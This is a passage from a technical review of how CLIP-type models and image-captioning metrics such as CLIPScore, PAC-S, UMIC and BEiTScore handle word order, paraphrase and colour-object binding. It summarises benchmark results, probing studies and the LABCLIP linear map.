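Changing the training captions helped more. Lavoie and colleagues' DeBias-CLIP makes three changes to the captions, which they added one at a time. Long-CLIP trained for the same number of passes found the right image for 75.2% of DOCCI descriptions. Leaving the summary out of one of the two captions used for each image raised this to 80.9%. Adding the other two changes, sampling the remaining sentences at random and padding the front of the caption, lowered it slightly to 79.7% but raised retrieval with short COCO captions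 from 42.2% to 43.0%. Most of the gain on long descriptions therefore came from removing the summary, which had let the model do well in training without using the rest of the text.

Models trained without images can also have an early bias. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* cites work on web search in which text-only embedding models gave most weight to the beginning of a document.

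### Small edits to a search query

In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Allie Tran and Luca Rossetto searched about a million still frames with seven CLIP-type models, using 190 queries from TRECVID, a yearly evaluation of video search. They then edited each query in ways meant to keep its meaning and compared the rankings from the original and edited versions. Their measure of the difference, instability, gives most weight to the top of the list. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

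The baseline instability was 0.568, so the rankings typically changed a great deal. Synonyms, paraphrases and cutting a query down to its keywords or nouns all changed them strongly. Shuffling the words of these shortened queries had less effect than the shortening itself. Tran and Rossetto take this as a sign of bag-of-words behaviour, but they did not shuffle full sentences, where changing the order could have had a larger effect.

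Even changing the punctuation altered the results. To compare such edits with larger ones, the study divided the instability by the distance the edit moved the query's embedding, and called this measure brittleness. Changes to punctuation and letter case had the highest brittleness, but dividing by a very small distance makes any change in the ranking look large. The study also compared the rankings with each other and not with the correct answers, so a reshuffled list could be as useful as the original, especially if many frames in the collection are alike.

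### True paraphrases against a false caption

*SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) adds a second true caption to 4,757 items from SugarCrepe to test how models handle paraphrase. A language model wrote the new captions and people corrected them. One picture has the true captions "A tractor and two boats beside the water" and "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". Its false caption, "A tractor and two boats far from the water", shares more words with the first true caption than the second true caption does.

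A model passes an item only if both true captions score higher with the image than the false one. Random scores would do this a third of the time. In a second version without the image, the two true captions must be closer to each other than either is to the false one, which also has a chance level of one third. The results for OpenAI's CLIP, in per cent, were:

| How the false caption differs | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | SugarCrepe++, text only |
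|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Two objects swapped | 59.2 | 45.2 | 19.7 |
| Two attributes swapped | 65.0 | 45.2 | 33.0 |
| One object replaced | 90.9 | 86.8 | 83.7 |
| One relation replaced | 70.5 | 56.3 | 38.6 |

People passed 97% to 100% of the items when shown the image. CLIP's fall from 59.2% to 45.2% on swapped objects is weak evidence that it fails with paraphrases, because random guessing also scores lower on the new test and CLIP is about as far above chance as before. The evidence is stronger for X-VLM, which fell from 64.9% to 31.1%, and for ALBEF, a similar model, which fell from 63.2% to 28.9%. Both scored below chance on the new test, so they often rated the false caption above at least one of the true ones.

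The text-only result is more telling for CLIP. When the false caption only swaps two objects, a strict bag-of-words model gives it the same embedding as the first true caption and so fails every item. CLIP passed 19.7%, which is better than a bag of words but below chance. It often embeds a sentence closer to one with the same words and a different meaning than to one with different words and the same meaning. Text-only sentence encoders have the same weakness, and the best that Dumpala and colleagues tested passed 47.4% of these items.

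### Position and syntax

A model can be sensitive to the position of a word without being sensitive to syntax, which settles who does what to whom. Suppose an encoder adds up its word vectors, as a bag of words does, but gives earlier words more weight. Take a photograph of a small dog chasing a large horse, and two captions:

- The dog is chasing the horse.
- The horse is chasing the dog.

Suppose the earlier noun has weight 2 and the later one weight 1, and the image matches "horse" with strength 2 and "dog" with strength 1, because the horse is larger. The other words contribute the same to both captions. The true caption, which names the dog first, scores $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 4$, and the false one, which names the horse first, scores $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$, so the model chooses the false one. In a second photograph, the horse chases the dog and the sizes are the same. Each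 caption gets the same score as before, but the one that names the horse first is now true, so the model chooses correctly. Over the two photographs it is right half the time, the same as chance.

The same numbers apply to "the dog and the horse" and "the horse and the dog". These mean the same thing, but one scores 4 and the other 5. In general, with weights $a$ and $b$ for the earlier and later noun, and an image embedding $u$, the gap between the two orders is

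$$(a - b)\,(u \cdot e_{\text{horse}} - u \cdot e_{\text{dog}})$$

where $e_{\text{horse}}$ and $e_{\text{dog}}$ are the word vectors. The verb does not appear in this expression, so the gap is the same whichever animal does the chasing. A strict bag of words has $a = b$ and no gap at all.

The example is simpler than CLIP, where attention lets words affect one another. But it explains how CLIP can penalise a reordering that keeps the meaning and still do little better than chance on swapped captions.

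## How captioning metrics score shuffled captions

Researchers also use CLIP's score to grade captions. A captioning model, which describes photographs in words, may produce thousands of captions, and having people rate them all is slow and expensive. Captioning metrics rate them automatically instead. If a metric relies on CLIP, any trouble CLIP has with word order can affect which captioning models score well.

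Older metrics compare the machine's caption with references, which are captions people wrote for the same photograph. Reference-free metrics use only the photograph and the caption. Three of these, CLIPScore, PAC-S and UMIC, have gone through the same shuffling test.

### CLIPScore, PAC-S and UMIC

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, took CLIP ViT-B/32 as released, without further training. They put the words "A photo depicts" in front of each caption, computed its embedding $v$ and the image embedding $u$, and defined

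$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \cdot \max(u \cdot v,\ 0)$$

Hessel et al. never observed a negative cosine similarity, and most values lay between about 0 and 0.4. CLIPScore multiplies them by 2.5 to stretch them to a range of about 0 to 1. This doesn't affect which of two captions scores higher. For example, similarities of 0.31 and 0.30 become 0.775 and 0.75.

CLIPScore agreed with human ratings better than widely used reference-based metrics such as SPICE and CIDEr did. On Flickr8K-Expert, where people graded captions from 1 to 4, its rank correlation with their grades was 0.512, compared with 0.449 for SPICE and 0.439 for CIDEr. On FOIL, where the false caption replaces one noun, such as "motorcycle" with "bicycle", it scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time. Neither test includes captions with scrambled words.

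PAC-S uses the same formula with a factor of 2 and a different embedding space. Its developers trained CLIP further on cleaner data, adding machine-generated images and captions as extra matching pairs. Because the added pairs all match, this training does not directly teach the model that a reordered caption is wrong. Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024) introduced a successor, PAC-S++.

UMIC is a cross-encoder. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *UMIC*, built it on UNITER, a model that had already learned to judge whether an image and a text belong together. UNITER produces a joint vector $h$ for the image $I$ and the caption $X$, which UMIC turns into a score between 0 and 1:

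$$S(I, X) = \text{sigmoid}(W h + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned weights. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on COCO. To choose the training errors, they looked at some of the worst-rated captions in two older datasets. They paired each true caption with four false ones, each made in a different way:

- replacing some of its nouns, verbs and adjectives
- taking a caption from another photograph
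- repeating or removing words
- putting its words in a random order

For a true caption $X$ and a false one $\hat{X}$, the training loss was

$$\max\left(0,\ 0.2 - \left(S(I, X) - S(I, \hat{X})\right)\right)$$

The loss falls to zero once the true caption scores at least 0.2 higher than the false one. Unlike CLIPScore and PAC-S, UMIC was therefore trained directly to score scrambled captions lower.

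### The test on 214,354 sentences

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2024), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, built their test from VQAv2, a large collection of questions and answers about photographs. They turned the answers into sentences that read like captions. The question "What colour is the cat?" with the answer "black", for example, would become "The cat is black". This gave them 214,354 sentences, and they scored each one against its photograph twice, once intact and once with its words shuffled. The mean scores were:

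| Metric | True sentence | Shuffled sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.469 | 0.450 | 0.019 |
| PAC-S | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.009 |
| UMIC | 0.400 | 0.211 | 0.189 |

These are not the raw outputs of the formulas above. Ahmadi and Agrawal min-max normalised each metric's scores, which means that they subtracted the metric's lowest score and divided by the distance between its lowest and highest:

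$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

So although PAC-S has a higher mean than CLIPScore, it does not necessarily rate the sentences more highly. The differences in the last column are also hard to compare, because each is a fraction of its metric's range, which a single extreme score can widen.

It is safer to compare how often each metric ranked the true sentence first, since normalisation doesn't change rankings. CLIPScore ranked the wrong sentence first in 34.32% of cases and UMIC in 9.18%, compared with 50% for random guessing. CLIPScore's success rate of about 66% is close to CLIP's 72% in Hsieh and colleagues' test with pairs from ARO, and UMIC's rate of about 91% is closer to the 96% that people achieved on that test.

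The preprint gives a corresponding figure of 43.05% for PAC-S, but its wording leaves unclear whether this is the failure rate or the success rate. It is probably the failure rate, because the gap between the two PAC-S means is even smaller than CLIPScore's. If it were the success rate, shuffled sentences would have scored higher than true ones in most cases despite their lower average, which is possible but unlikely.

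Ahmadi and Agrawal conclude that CLIPScore and PAC-S are largely insensitive to sentence structure. Shuffling a caption changes its CLIPScore only slightly, but the metric still scores the true order higher about two-thirds of the time.

### More objects can outweigh broken order

Ahmadi and Agrawal also compared shuffled captions that named three objects in an image with intact captions that named one. For a photograph of a pizza on a table with a knife beside it, the shuffled caption might be "Pizza a there table knife are a and a" and the intact one "There is a knife." On average, CLIPScore and PAC-S scored the shuffled captions higher, while UMIC scored the intact captions higher.

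All three metrics also respond to the size of the object that a caption mentions. "There is a pizza" and "There is a knife" are equally true, but the pizza fills more of the photograph, so a scrambled sentence about the pizza starts with an advantage over an intact sentence about the knife. How much scrambling it takes to cancel this advantage depends on the metric.

Charles, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Auditing Reference-Free Vision-Language Metrics*, repeated the shuffling test on ordinary human captions for 5,000 COCO photographs. They tested CLIPScore and PAC-S but left out UMIC. The mean scores were:

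| Caption and photograph | CLIPScore | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|
| Both unchanged | 0.3077 | 0.8204 |
| Caption in reverse word order | 0.2836 | 0.8015 |
| Caption in random word order | 0.2769 | 0.7937 |
| Photograph in black and white | 0.2996 | 0.8110 |

The CLIPScore values appear to be plain cosine similarities, without the factor of 2.5, which is why they are so much lower than the PAC-S values. Random word order lowered CLIPScore by 10.0% and PAC-S by 3.3%. Reversing the words lowered them slightly less, by 7.8% and 2.3% respectively.

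A loss of 10% is hard to judge by itself because even a poor caption scores well above zero. The same audit also scored short true captions of the form "There is a bicycle". In its test of object position, these averaged about 0.228 on CLIPScore and 0.681 on PAC-S, considerably lower than full human captions in random order. This comparison is looser than Ahmadi and Agrawal's because the two kinds of caption differ in length, wording and the number of objects they name, but the result is consistent with theirs. Longer captions also tended to get higher CLIPScores in this audit, with a rank correlation of 0.21.

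Edits that do not change the meaning can move the scores about as much as shuffling does. *Do Image–Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) tested five metrics, including CLIPScore, PAC-S and UMIC, on small spatial edits to images and simple changes of phrasing. These edits shifted scores by about 6% to 9% on average, and such shifts reversed the order of two captioning systems that differed by only 0.7% in up to 37% of cases. A 3% to 10% loss from shuffling is therefore within the metrics' ordinary variation. However, the figures are averages over different metrics and data, so they don't show that CLIPScore treats a shuffled caption exactly like a harmless paraphrase.

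Charles and colleagues found that CLIPScore and PAC-S were less sensitive to false statements than to shuffled word order. When a caption put one object on the wrong side of another, the average CLIPScore rose slightly, from 0.2301 to 0.2340, and PAC-S fell from 0.6670 to 0.6626. Random word order lowered both scores by much more than these changes, although it only makes the relation between the objects unclear and doesn't state a false one.

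### Why UMIC reacts more strongly

UMIC may do better than CLIPScore because it was trained on captions with permuted word order, or because it processes the image and text together. Ahmadi and Agrawal's test does not separate these two possible causes.

UMIC's training can explain much of this result. Fine-tuning rewarded UMIC for scoring the true caption at least 0.2 above the scrambled one, and the normalised gap in the test was 0.189. Because UMIC's scores lie between 0 and 1, the raw gap cannot have been larger than that, so on average it fell somewhat short of the training margin. The test also used a perturbation that UMIC had seen in training, on photographs from the same source, since VQAv2 takes its images from COCO. The low failure rate therefore does not show how UMIC would handle other kinds of reordering.

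Processing image and text together is probably not enough for a model to reliably tell a true caption from shuffled ones. BLIP's cross-encoder also processes them together, but Lin and colleagues found that it picked the true caption on COCO Order only 45.1% of the time. However, BLIP and UNITER are different models, and in COCO Order the true caption must outscore four shuffled captions instead of one.

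Lee and colleagues also evaluated UNITER's matching score before their fine-tuning, under the name UMIC-C. It agreed with human ratings almost as well as the finished metric, UMIC, with a correlation of 0.554 against 0.561 on the Composite dataset and 0.299 against 0.328 on CapEval1k, which they collected themselves. If researchers scored the shuffled sentences with UMIC-C, the difference from UMIC would show the effect of the fine-tuning, and the difference from CLIPScore would show the combined effect of joint processing and UNITER's other pretraining. Fine-tuning a CLIP model on reordered captions would test this kind of training without joint processing.

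UMIC may also have learned only to penalise bad grammar, which is enough to pass this kind of test, as the blind baselines on ARO showed. Scoring the same sentences with unrelated photographs would help test this.

### Metrics that use human references

Reference-based metrics depend on word order to different degrees, and the dependence follows from how they are built. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many of the candidate's n-grams (runs of $n$ neighbouring words) also occur in a reference. Let $p_n$ be the share of the candidate's n-grams with a match. Then

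$$\text{BLEU-}N = B \cdot \left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_N\right)^{1/N}$$

where $B$ is a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference and equals 1 otherwise. BLEU-1 uses only single words and so ignores order completely. BLEU-4 uses runs of up to four words.

Take "the horse is eating the grass" as the only reference. The candidate "the grass is eating the horse" contains the same six words, so $p_1 = 1$. Four of its five word pairs also occur in the reference ("the grass", "is eating", "eating the" and "the horse"), so $p_2 = 4/5$. Only one of its four triples, "is eating the", occurs there, so $p_3 = 1/4$, and none of its three runs of four words do. The scores for this and two other candidates are:

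| Candidate | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the horse is eating the grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the grass is eating the horse | 1 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0 |
| grass the eating horse is the | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| a pony grazes in a field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BLEU-2 penalises the scrambled caption more than the false one, because swapping two nouns leaves most neighbouring words together. BLEU-4 gives both captions zero, but it also gives zero to "a pony grazes in a field", a reasonable description of the same photograph that shares no words with the reference. Real evaluations use several references and average over many captions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hessel and colleagues dropped references to avoid this weakness.

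CIDEr also compares n-grams, giving more weight to rare ones, so it can detect reordering. SPICE uses a parser to convert the captions into graphs of objects, attributes and relations, then compares the graphs. In principle it can distinguish who is eating whom, provided that the parser can parse the sentence. RefCLIPScore, Hessel and colleagues' extension of CLIPScore to use reference captions, compares CLIP's embeddings of the captions. It doesn't count neighbouring words, so any sensitivity to order has to come from CLIP's text encoder, as in CLIPScore.

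BLEU-4, which is sensitive to word order, agrees with human ratings hardly better than BLEU-1, which is not. On Flickr8K-Expert, Hessel and colleagues measured a correlation with human grades of 0.323 for BLEU-1 and 0.308 for BLEU-4. Lee and colleagues found BLEU-4 ahead on Composite, with 0.439 against 0.406, but only slightly ahead on CapEval1k, with 0.238 against 0.233, even though CapEval1k's raters were told to consider fluency as well as relevance and descriptiveness.

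The likely reason is that these datasets contain few badly ordered captions. People wrote all the captions in Flickr8K, though some were written for other photographs, and the captions in CapEval1k come from fairly good captioning models. If almost every caption is well formed, a metric can ignore word order and lose little agreement with the ratings. CLIPScore's high correlation with human judgement is therefore consistent with its results on shuffled sentences, and is not evidence that it handles word order.

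### Metrics for generated images

Developers of image generators also need to know whether a picture matches its prompt, and many use CLIPScore for this. TIFA instead has a language model write questions about the prompt, such as "Is there a dog?" and "Is the dog purple?", and a visual question answering (VQA) model answers them from the picture. The score is the share of correct answers. DSG (Davidsonian Scene Graph) works similarly but makes some questions depend on others, so that "Is the dog purple?" counts as correct only if the VQA model has also found a dog. VPEval has the language model write small programs that call on an object detector, a text reader and a VQA model.

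Splitting the prompt into questions shifts part of the word-order problem to the language model, which has to work out that "purple" belongs to "dog". But the VQA model must still use word order to answer a question that contains a relation, such as "Is the dog to the left of the cat?"

Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, tested these metrics and CLIPScore on images made from COCO and Winoground captions. They shuffled the words of the caption for CLIPScore and the words of each question for the other three, so that "What are the animals in the image?" might become "image animals are what in the the?". All four metrics gave lower scores after shuffling, and CLIPScore changed least. Ross and colleagues describe it as acting mostly as a bag of words.

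The comparison is not quite even. When Ross and colleagues shuffled the questions, the language model had already read the prompt in its correct order, so the test measures how well a VQA model handles a garbled question, not the effect of shuffling the prompt itself. A VQA model may also fail because it cannot understand the garbled question, whereas CLIP does not have to answer one.

Lower scores after shuffling do not prove that question-based metrics check word order against the picture. Ross and colleagues replaced the VQA model with Flan-T5-XL, a language model that received the questions but no image, and the scores were only slightly lower than with the image. They attribute this to how the questions are written. The correct answer is nearly always "yes" or the first of several options, and VQA models tend to give those answers anyway. However, all the scores dropped sharply when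 they paired the questions with random images, so the VQA models did use the pictures to some extent.

VQAScore is simpler. It gives a large VQA model one question, "Does this figure show" followed by the whole text, and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. Because the text isn't split up, the model receives its full word order along with the image.

### BEiTScore and other recent metrics

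The newest captioning metrics include shuffled captions in their training. *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) starts from BEiT-3, a cross-encoder already trained to answer questions about images, and trains it further in two stages. In Stage 1 the model learns to tell true captions from false ones. Some of the false captions are fluent sentences that a language model wrote by changing an object, a number, a spatial relation or the roles of the participants. Others are copies of the true caption with repeated words or with shuffled words or sentences. In Stage 2 the model learns to predict human ratings.

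Gomes and colleagues compared BEiTScore with other metrics on fluent false captions, including the swaps in SugarCrepe. The table gives accuracy on the swaps and the Group score on Winoground, both as percentages. FLEUR is a metric based on a large language model that takes the image as input. Both BEiTScore rows are for the larger of its two versions.

| Metric | SugarCrepe, objects swapped | SugarCrepe, attributes swapped | Winoground, Group |
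|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIPScore (ViT-B) | 61.2 | 68.0 | 8.5 |
| PAC-S (ViT-B) | 60.8 | 68.2 | 6.8 |
| PAC-S++ (ViT-B) | 66.5 | 70.6 | 6.5 |
| FLEUR | 86.5 | 88.7 | 28.8 |
| VQAScore | 82.9 | 93.5 | 44.8 |
| BEiTScore without Stage 1 | 83.3 | 89.6 | 27.0 |
| BEiTScore | 88.6 | 94.0 | 34.5 |

PAC-S is no better than CLIPScore here, and PAC-S++ is only a little better on the swaps, although Charles and colleagues say it is more sensitive to faulty syntax. All the metrics that process image and text together do much better. VQAScore scores highest on Winoground, but it uses a model with about 11.5 billion parameters, while the larger BEiTScore model has 675 million.

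The version without Stage 1 helps answer the question that UMIC left open, because it reads image and text jointly but has had no training on shuffled or deliberately falsified captions. It still beats CLIPScore by more than 20 points on both kinds of swap, so joint processing, together with BEiT-3's earlier training in answering questions, accounts for most of the gain in the large model. Stage 1 matters more in the small model, where it raised accuracy from 69.4% to 80.0% on object swaps and from 76.1% to 89.0% on attribute swaps. Stage 1 mixes many types of false caption, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the shuffled ones. They also cover only fluent captions with exchanged words, and a metric may handle those well and scrambled text badly, or the reverse.

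BEiTScore's accuracy is not entirely due to the image either. On the part of VALSE where the false caption reverses who does what to whom, BEiTScore's large version chose the correct caption 93.9% of the time and CLIPScore 59.8%. But Udandarao and colleagues found that LLaMA scored 88.6% without the image, so a high score is weak evidence that a metric used it. Winoground is a better test, because no metric can pass it without the images.

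Stage 1 made little difference to agreement with human ratings. The large model's correlation rose from 0.578 to 0.602 on Flickr8K-Expert and stayed at 0.595 on Composite, while its Winoground score rose from 27.0% to 34.5%. Gomes and colleagues conclude that correlation with ratings is not enough to assess a metric, as the BLEU-1 and BLEU-4 results also suggest.

### Whether a relevance metric should penalise bad grammar

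Charles and colleagues argue that a metric should clearly lower its score when a sentence loses its grammatical structure, so they count high scores for shuffled captions as a failure. Lee and colleagues included shuffled captions in UMIC's training because they found that bad grammar was one of the three main types of error in the captions people had rated worst. The case for penalising shuffled captions is strongest when developers use a metric as a training signal. A captioning model trained to maximise CLIPScore gains from naming more of the objects in the picture and loses little if the sentence becomes ungrammatical. Gomes and colleagues warn that repeating keywords can raise the score of CLIP-based metrics even when the caption gets no better.

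CLIPScore is meant to measure whether a caption fits an image. Hessel and colleagues describe it as complementary to metrics that compare text with text, and recommend reporting it together with a strong reference-based metric such as SPICE. A person who reads "grass the eating horse is the" next to a photograph of a grazing horse could reasonably call it relevant but badly written. If one score covers both relevance and grammar, a low score could mean either that the caption describes the wrong scene or that it describes the right scene badly. A small grammar classifier can check the writing separately. The argument for penalising bad grammar is even weaker for generated images, because the metric is meant to judge the picture, not the wording of the prompt.

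This defence covers only shuffles that leave the meaning recoverable. Other shuffles make the caption false, for example by exchanging the colours of two objects. Random shuffling produces both kinds, so CLIPScore's failure rate of 34.32% includes some cases where tolerance is defensible and others where it is an error. Its 61.2% on SugarCrepe's object swaps is stronger evidence against it as a measure of relevance, because those captions are fluent but wrong about the picture.

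## What the embeddings store about sentence structure

The probes on coloured animals showed that CLIP can choose the wrong caption even when its embeddings record which colour belongs to which object. In such cases, a small correction applied to the finished embeddings might be enough. If the information were missing, only retraining the encoders could help.

### Probing for the colour of one object

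Koishigarina and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each kind of object. For the cubes in CLEVR, they took the two-object scenes that contain a cube and computed the frozen embedding $x$ of the image, or of a caption such as "red cube and blue sphere". They then trained a classifier to predict the cube's colour:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a}\,(w_a \cdot x + b_a)$$

Here $a$ runs over the eight possible colours, and the probe learns the weights $w_a$ and $b_a$. Counting words doesn't solve this task, because the caption contains both "red" and "blue" whichever object is red. No combination of two coloured objects appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising scenes.

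They did the same with two sets of computer-drawn animals. In PUG:SPAR, the colour or texture of an animal depends on its position, since the animal on the left is always blue or grassy and the one on the right always red or stony. A probe could exploit this, so the researchers made PUG:SPARE, in which colour and position vary independently. The results for CLIP ViT-L/14, in per cent, were:

| Data | Chance for the probes | Probe on image | Probe on text | CLIP's choice between true and swapped caption |
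|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 12.5 | 96 | 100 | 58 |
| PUG:SPAR | 25 | 99 | 99 | 53 |
| PUG:SPARE | 12.5 | 95 | 100 | 50 |

The probes identified almost every colour, but CLIP itself chose the correct caption about 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. With smaller CLIP models, the probes were similarly accurate, at 90% to 92% for images on CLEVR and PUG:SPARE and 99% for text.

A better yardstick than chance is the accuracy that a bag of words would allow. In CLEVR, both objects have the same colour in one combination out of eight. If an embedding recorded only which colours are present, a probe could be right in those scenes and would have to guess between two colours in the others:

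$$\tfrac{1}{8} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{7}{8} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.56$$

The baseline can be even higher in other tests. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) calculates that, in its test, a guesser who knew only which features were present and assumed that every combination of them existed would be right 71.9% of the time.

Koishigarina and colleagues also built a bag-of-words control. They reset CLIP's encoders to random weights, trained them only to predict which colours occur in the input, and ran the probes on the new embeddings. The probes were right 66% of the time for images and 85% for text. Both figures are above 56%, so the control was not a strict bag of words. Its training did not penalise the encoders for also recording which object had which colour. The 100% for CLIP's text embeddings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probes reached 85% even with a text encoder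 that was not trained to record those pairings. The evidence from images is stronger, because CLIP scored 30 points above the control.

The text probes' accuracy stayed above 80% as the number of objects grew from two to ten. The image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%, but when a scene held several cubes, these probes had to get every cube's colour right.

Koishigarina and colleagues also tested the image embedding with a visual search task. Each picture contained green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained a single red sphere. Its colour and shape both occur elsewhere in the picture, so only their combination is unique. For each number of objects, they trained a linear classifier on 800 image embeddings and tested it on 100 others. It detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in pictures of up to 35 objects. CLIP itself did no better than chance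 at choosing between a caption that mentioned the red sphere and one that didn't. The classifier is unlikely to have succeeded by counting features. A picture with a red sphere has one more red object than it has cubes, so a bag of features could in principle solve the task, but the count would have to be accurate to within one among dozens of objects.

### A linear map that recovers the pairing

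If both embeddings record the pairing of colours and objects but in different ways, a simple conversion might bring them into agreement. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with LABCLIP, which leaves both encoders frozen and multiplies the text embedding $v$ by a matrix $A$ before comparing it with the image embedding $u$:

$$\text{score}(u, v) = u \cdot (A v)$$

The matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and training adjusts it with the contrastive loss. For ViT-B/32 it has about 262,000 entries, against 151 million parameters in the whole model. In the standard version, each training batch also contains reordered captions as hard negatives. These are captions with swapped colours for the synthetic scenes, and captions with shuffled nouns and adjectives for COCO. The researchers also trained a version without these negatives. The results in per cent, with ViT-L/14 for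 the two synthetic sets and ViT-B/32 for the rest, were:

| Test | Chance | CLIP | LABCLIP without hard negatives | LABCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, colours swapped | 50 | 58 | 95 | 95 |
| PUG:SPARE, colours swapped | 50 | 50 | 90 | 94 |
| COCO Order | 20 | 48 | 32 | 81 |
| Flickr30k Order | 20 | 60 | 42 | 84 |
| ARO, relations | 50 | 63 | 59 | 82 |
| ARO, attributes | 50 | 63 | 64 | 69 |
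| SugarCrepe, swaps | 50 | 62 | 69 | 74 |
| COCO, image Recall@1 | 0.02 | 30 | 41 | 41 |

The rise from 58% to 95% on CLEVR is good evidence that the information was already in the embeddings. The rise from 48% to 81% on COCO Order is much weaker evidence, because a linear map can also learn to penalise scrambled text whatever the image shows. In LABCLIP, as in plain CLIP, part of the score depends only on the text. That part is $(A^{\top}\bar{u}) \cdot v$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average image embedding, and training can adjust $A$ to make it lower for scrambled captions. This would be enough to pass COCO Order, where the false captions are always the scrambled ones.

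A fixed preference for one caption over another would not help on CLEVR, because "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" are equally ordinary and each is the true caption of some images. A preference learned from the training captions would even do harm. About 80% of the colour combinations were in the training set, so the swapped version of a test caption had usually been a true caption in training, and the preference would favour it over the correct one.

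The version without hard negatives fits this reading. It did just as well on CLEVR and ordinary retrieval but scored 32% on COCO Order, below unmodified CLIP. The gain on COCO Order therefore came entirely from training on scrambled captions. On SugarCrepe's swaps, where both captions are fluent, the map gained 7 points without hard negatives and 12 with them, so some of the improvement carries over to natural text.

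LABCLIP's large gain on ARO's relations did not extend to other tests of spatial relations. On What's Up, LABCLIP trained on COCO scored 31%, the same as CLIP, and on two similar sets of photographs it scored within one point of CLIP. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained the map on half of each spatial dataset and tested it on the other half, its scores rose to between 54% and 64%. The embeddings may therefore hold some spatial information, although the map could also have learned which prepositions are common in those datasets.

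Anudeep and Poddar trained a scorer of the same form, $u^{\top} M v$, on ColorSwap and tested it on Winoground. Its Group score rose by at most 0.75 points, so what a map learns about colours seems to help little with Winoground's roles and relations. LABCLIP also lowers CLIP's accuracy at naming single objects in ImageNet photos from 56% to 46%.

### What a linear probe can prove

Linear probes suit CLIP because they are simple and because CLIP's score for a given image is itself a linear function of the text embedding. The score is a weighted sum of the text embedding's entries, with the image embedding $u$ supplying the weights, as the weight vector $w_a$ does in a probe. If no linear probe could separate captions with a red cube from captions with a blue one, no image embedding could either.

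A successful probe shows that a suitable weight vector exists. It does not show that the embeddings of images with red cubes point in that direction, and in CLIP they mostly don't. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights that their probes had learned for images with those learned for text. The cosine similarity between them was 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE, and after the linear map it rose to 0.75 and 0.65. (*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) traces the mismatch to the complicated way in which CLIP combines concepts into objects.)

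A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information may be there in another form, or the probe may have been trained on too few examples. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* applied several kinds of probe to DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. Linear probes recovered the least about which features belonged together. Quadratic probes, which can also multiply pairs of entries in the embedding, did nearly as well as deep neural networks. A larger model built on top of the embedding could use the information that linear probes miss, but a dot product could not.

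### Relations in the sentence vector

Garg and Shani studied relations in CLIP's text encoder and found much less. They generated captions from the object labels in Visual Genome, most of them five short sentences long, such as "A walking giraffe is near a standing ostrich." They then changed one word or phrase per caption, replacing either a colour (red with blue) or a spatial relation (on with beneath). The probe learned from the original captions to name the colour or relation in question, and they tested it on altered captions from other images. Their measure is

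$$\text{EICS} = \Pr\left[f(h(\tilde{x})) = \tilde{y}\right] - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered caption, $\tilde{y}$ is the new colour or relation, $h$ is the end marker's vector, $f$ is the probe, and $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of possible answers (12 colours or 16 relations). It is zero at chance. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on plain word counts.

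For colours, the probe on CLIP's vector scored 0.312 and the probe on word counts scored 0.332. For relations, they scored 0.070 and 0.372. These relation scores mean that the CLIP probe named the new relation about 13% of the time and the word-count probe 43%, compared with 6% for random guessing. Even the word-count probe was far below 100% because a caption can contain several relations and the probe isn't told which one is meant.

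This test changes a caption's words rather than their order, for example by replacing "on" with "beneath", so a bag of words can detect the change. CLIP did worse than a bag of words because its sentence vector had lost much of the information about which relation the caption named. Changing the relation barely moved the vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992 between the original and altered captions, compared with 0.943 for colour changes.

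Garg and Shani could still identify the relation by probing the vectors of its own tokens, with a score of 0.930 against a maximum of 0.938. They point out that this shows only that the word is identifiable at its own position, not that the encoder has computed how the objects relate. The loss happens when the encoder condenses the caption into one vector. Averaging the vectors of all tokens instead of using the end marker's vector helped little; the score was 0.093.

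Larger CLIP models did no better than ViT-B/32. SigLIP scored 0.038 on relations and LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.115, both well below the score for word counts. Some of CLIP's errors were mix-ups between near-synonyms. Treating words such as "above" and "over" as the same answer raised its score to 0.227, still below the 0.375 for word counts. The probe had only about 1,200 training captions, so more data might have revealed a faint signal. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the score only from 0.066 to 0.086 on the same data split, so a non-linear code is unlikely to explain much of the loss.

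CLIP also shows this weakness when matching captions to images. On a sample of photographs, it scored the original caption higher than one with a changed colour 62% of the time. When a spatial relation was changed instead, it scored the original higher only 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Swapping subject and object

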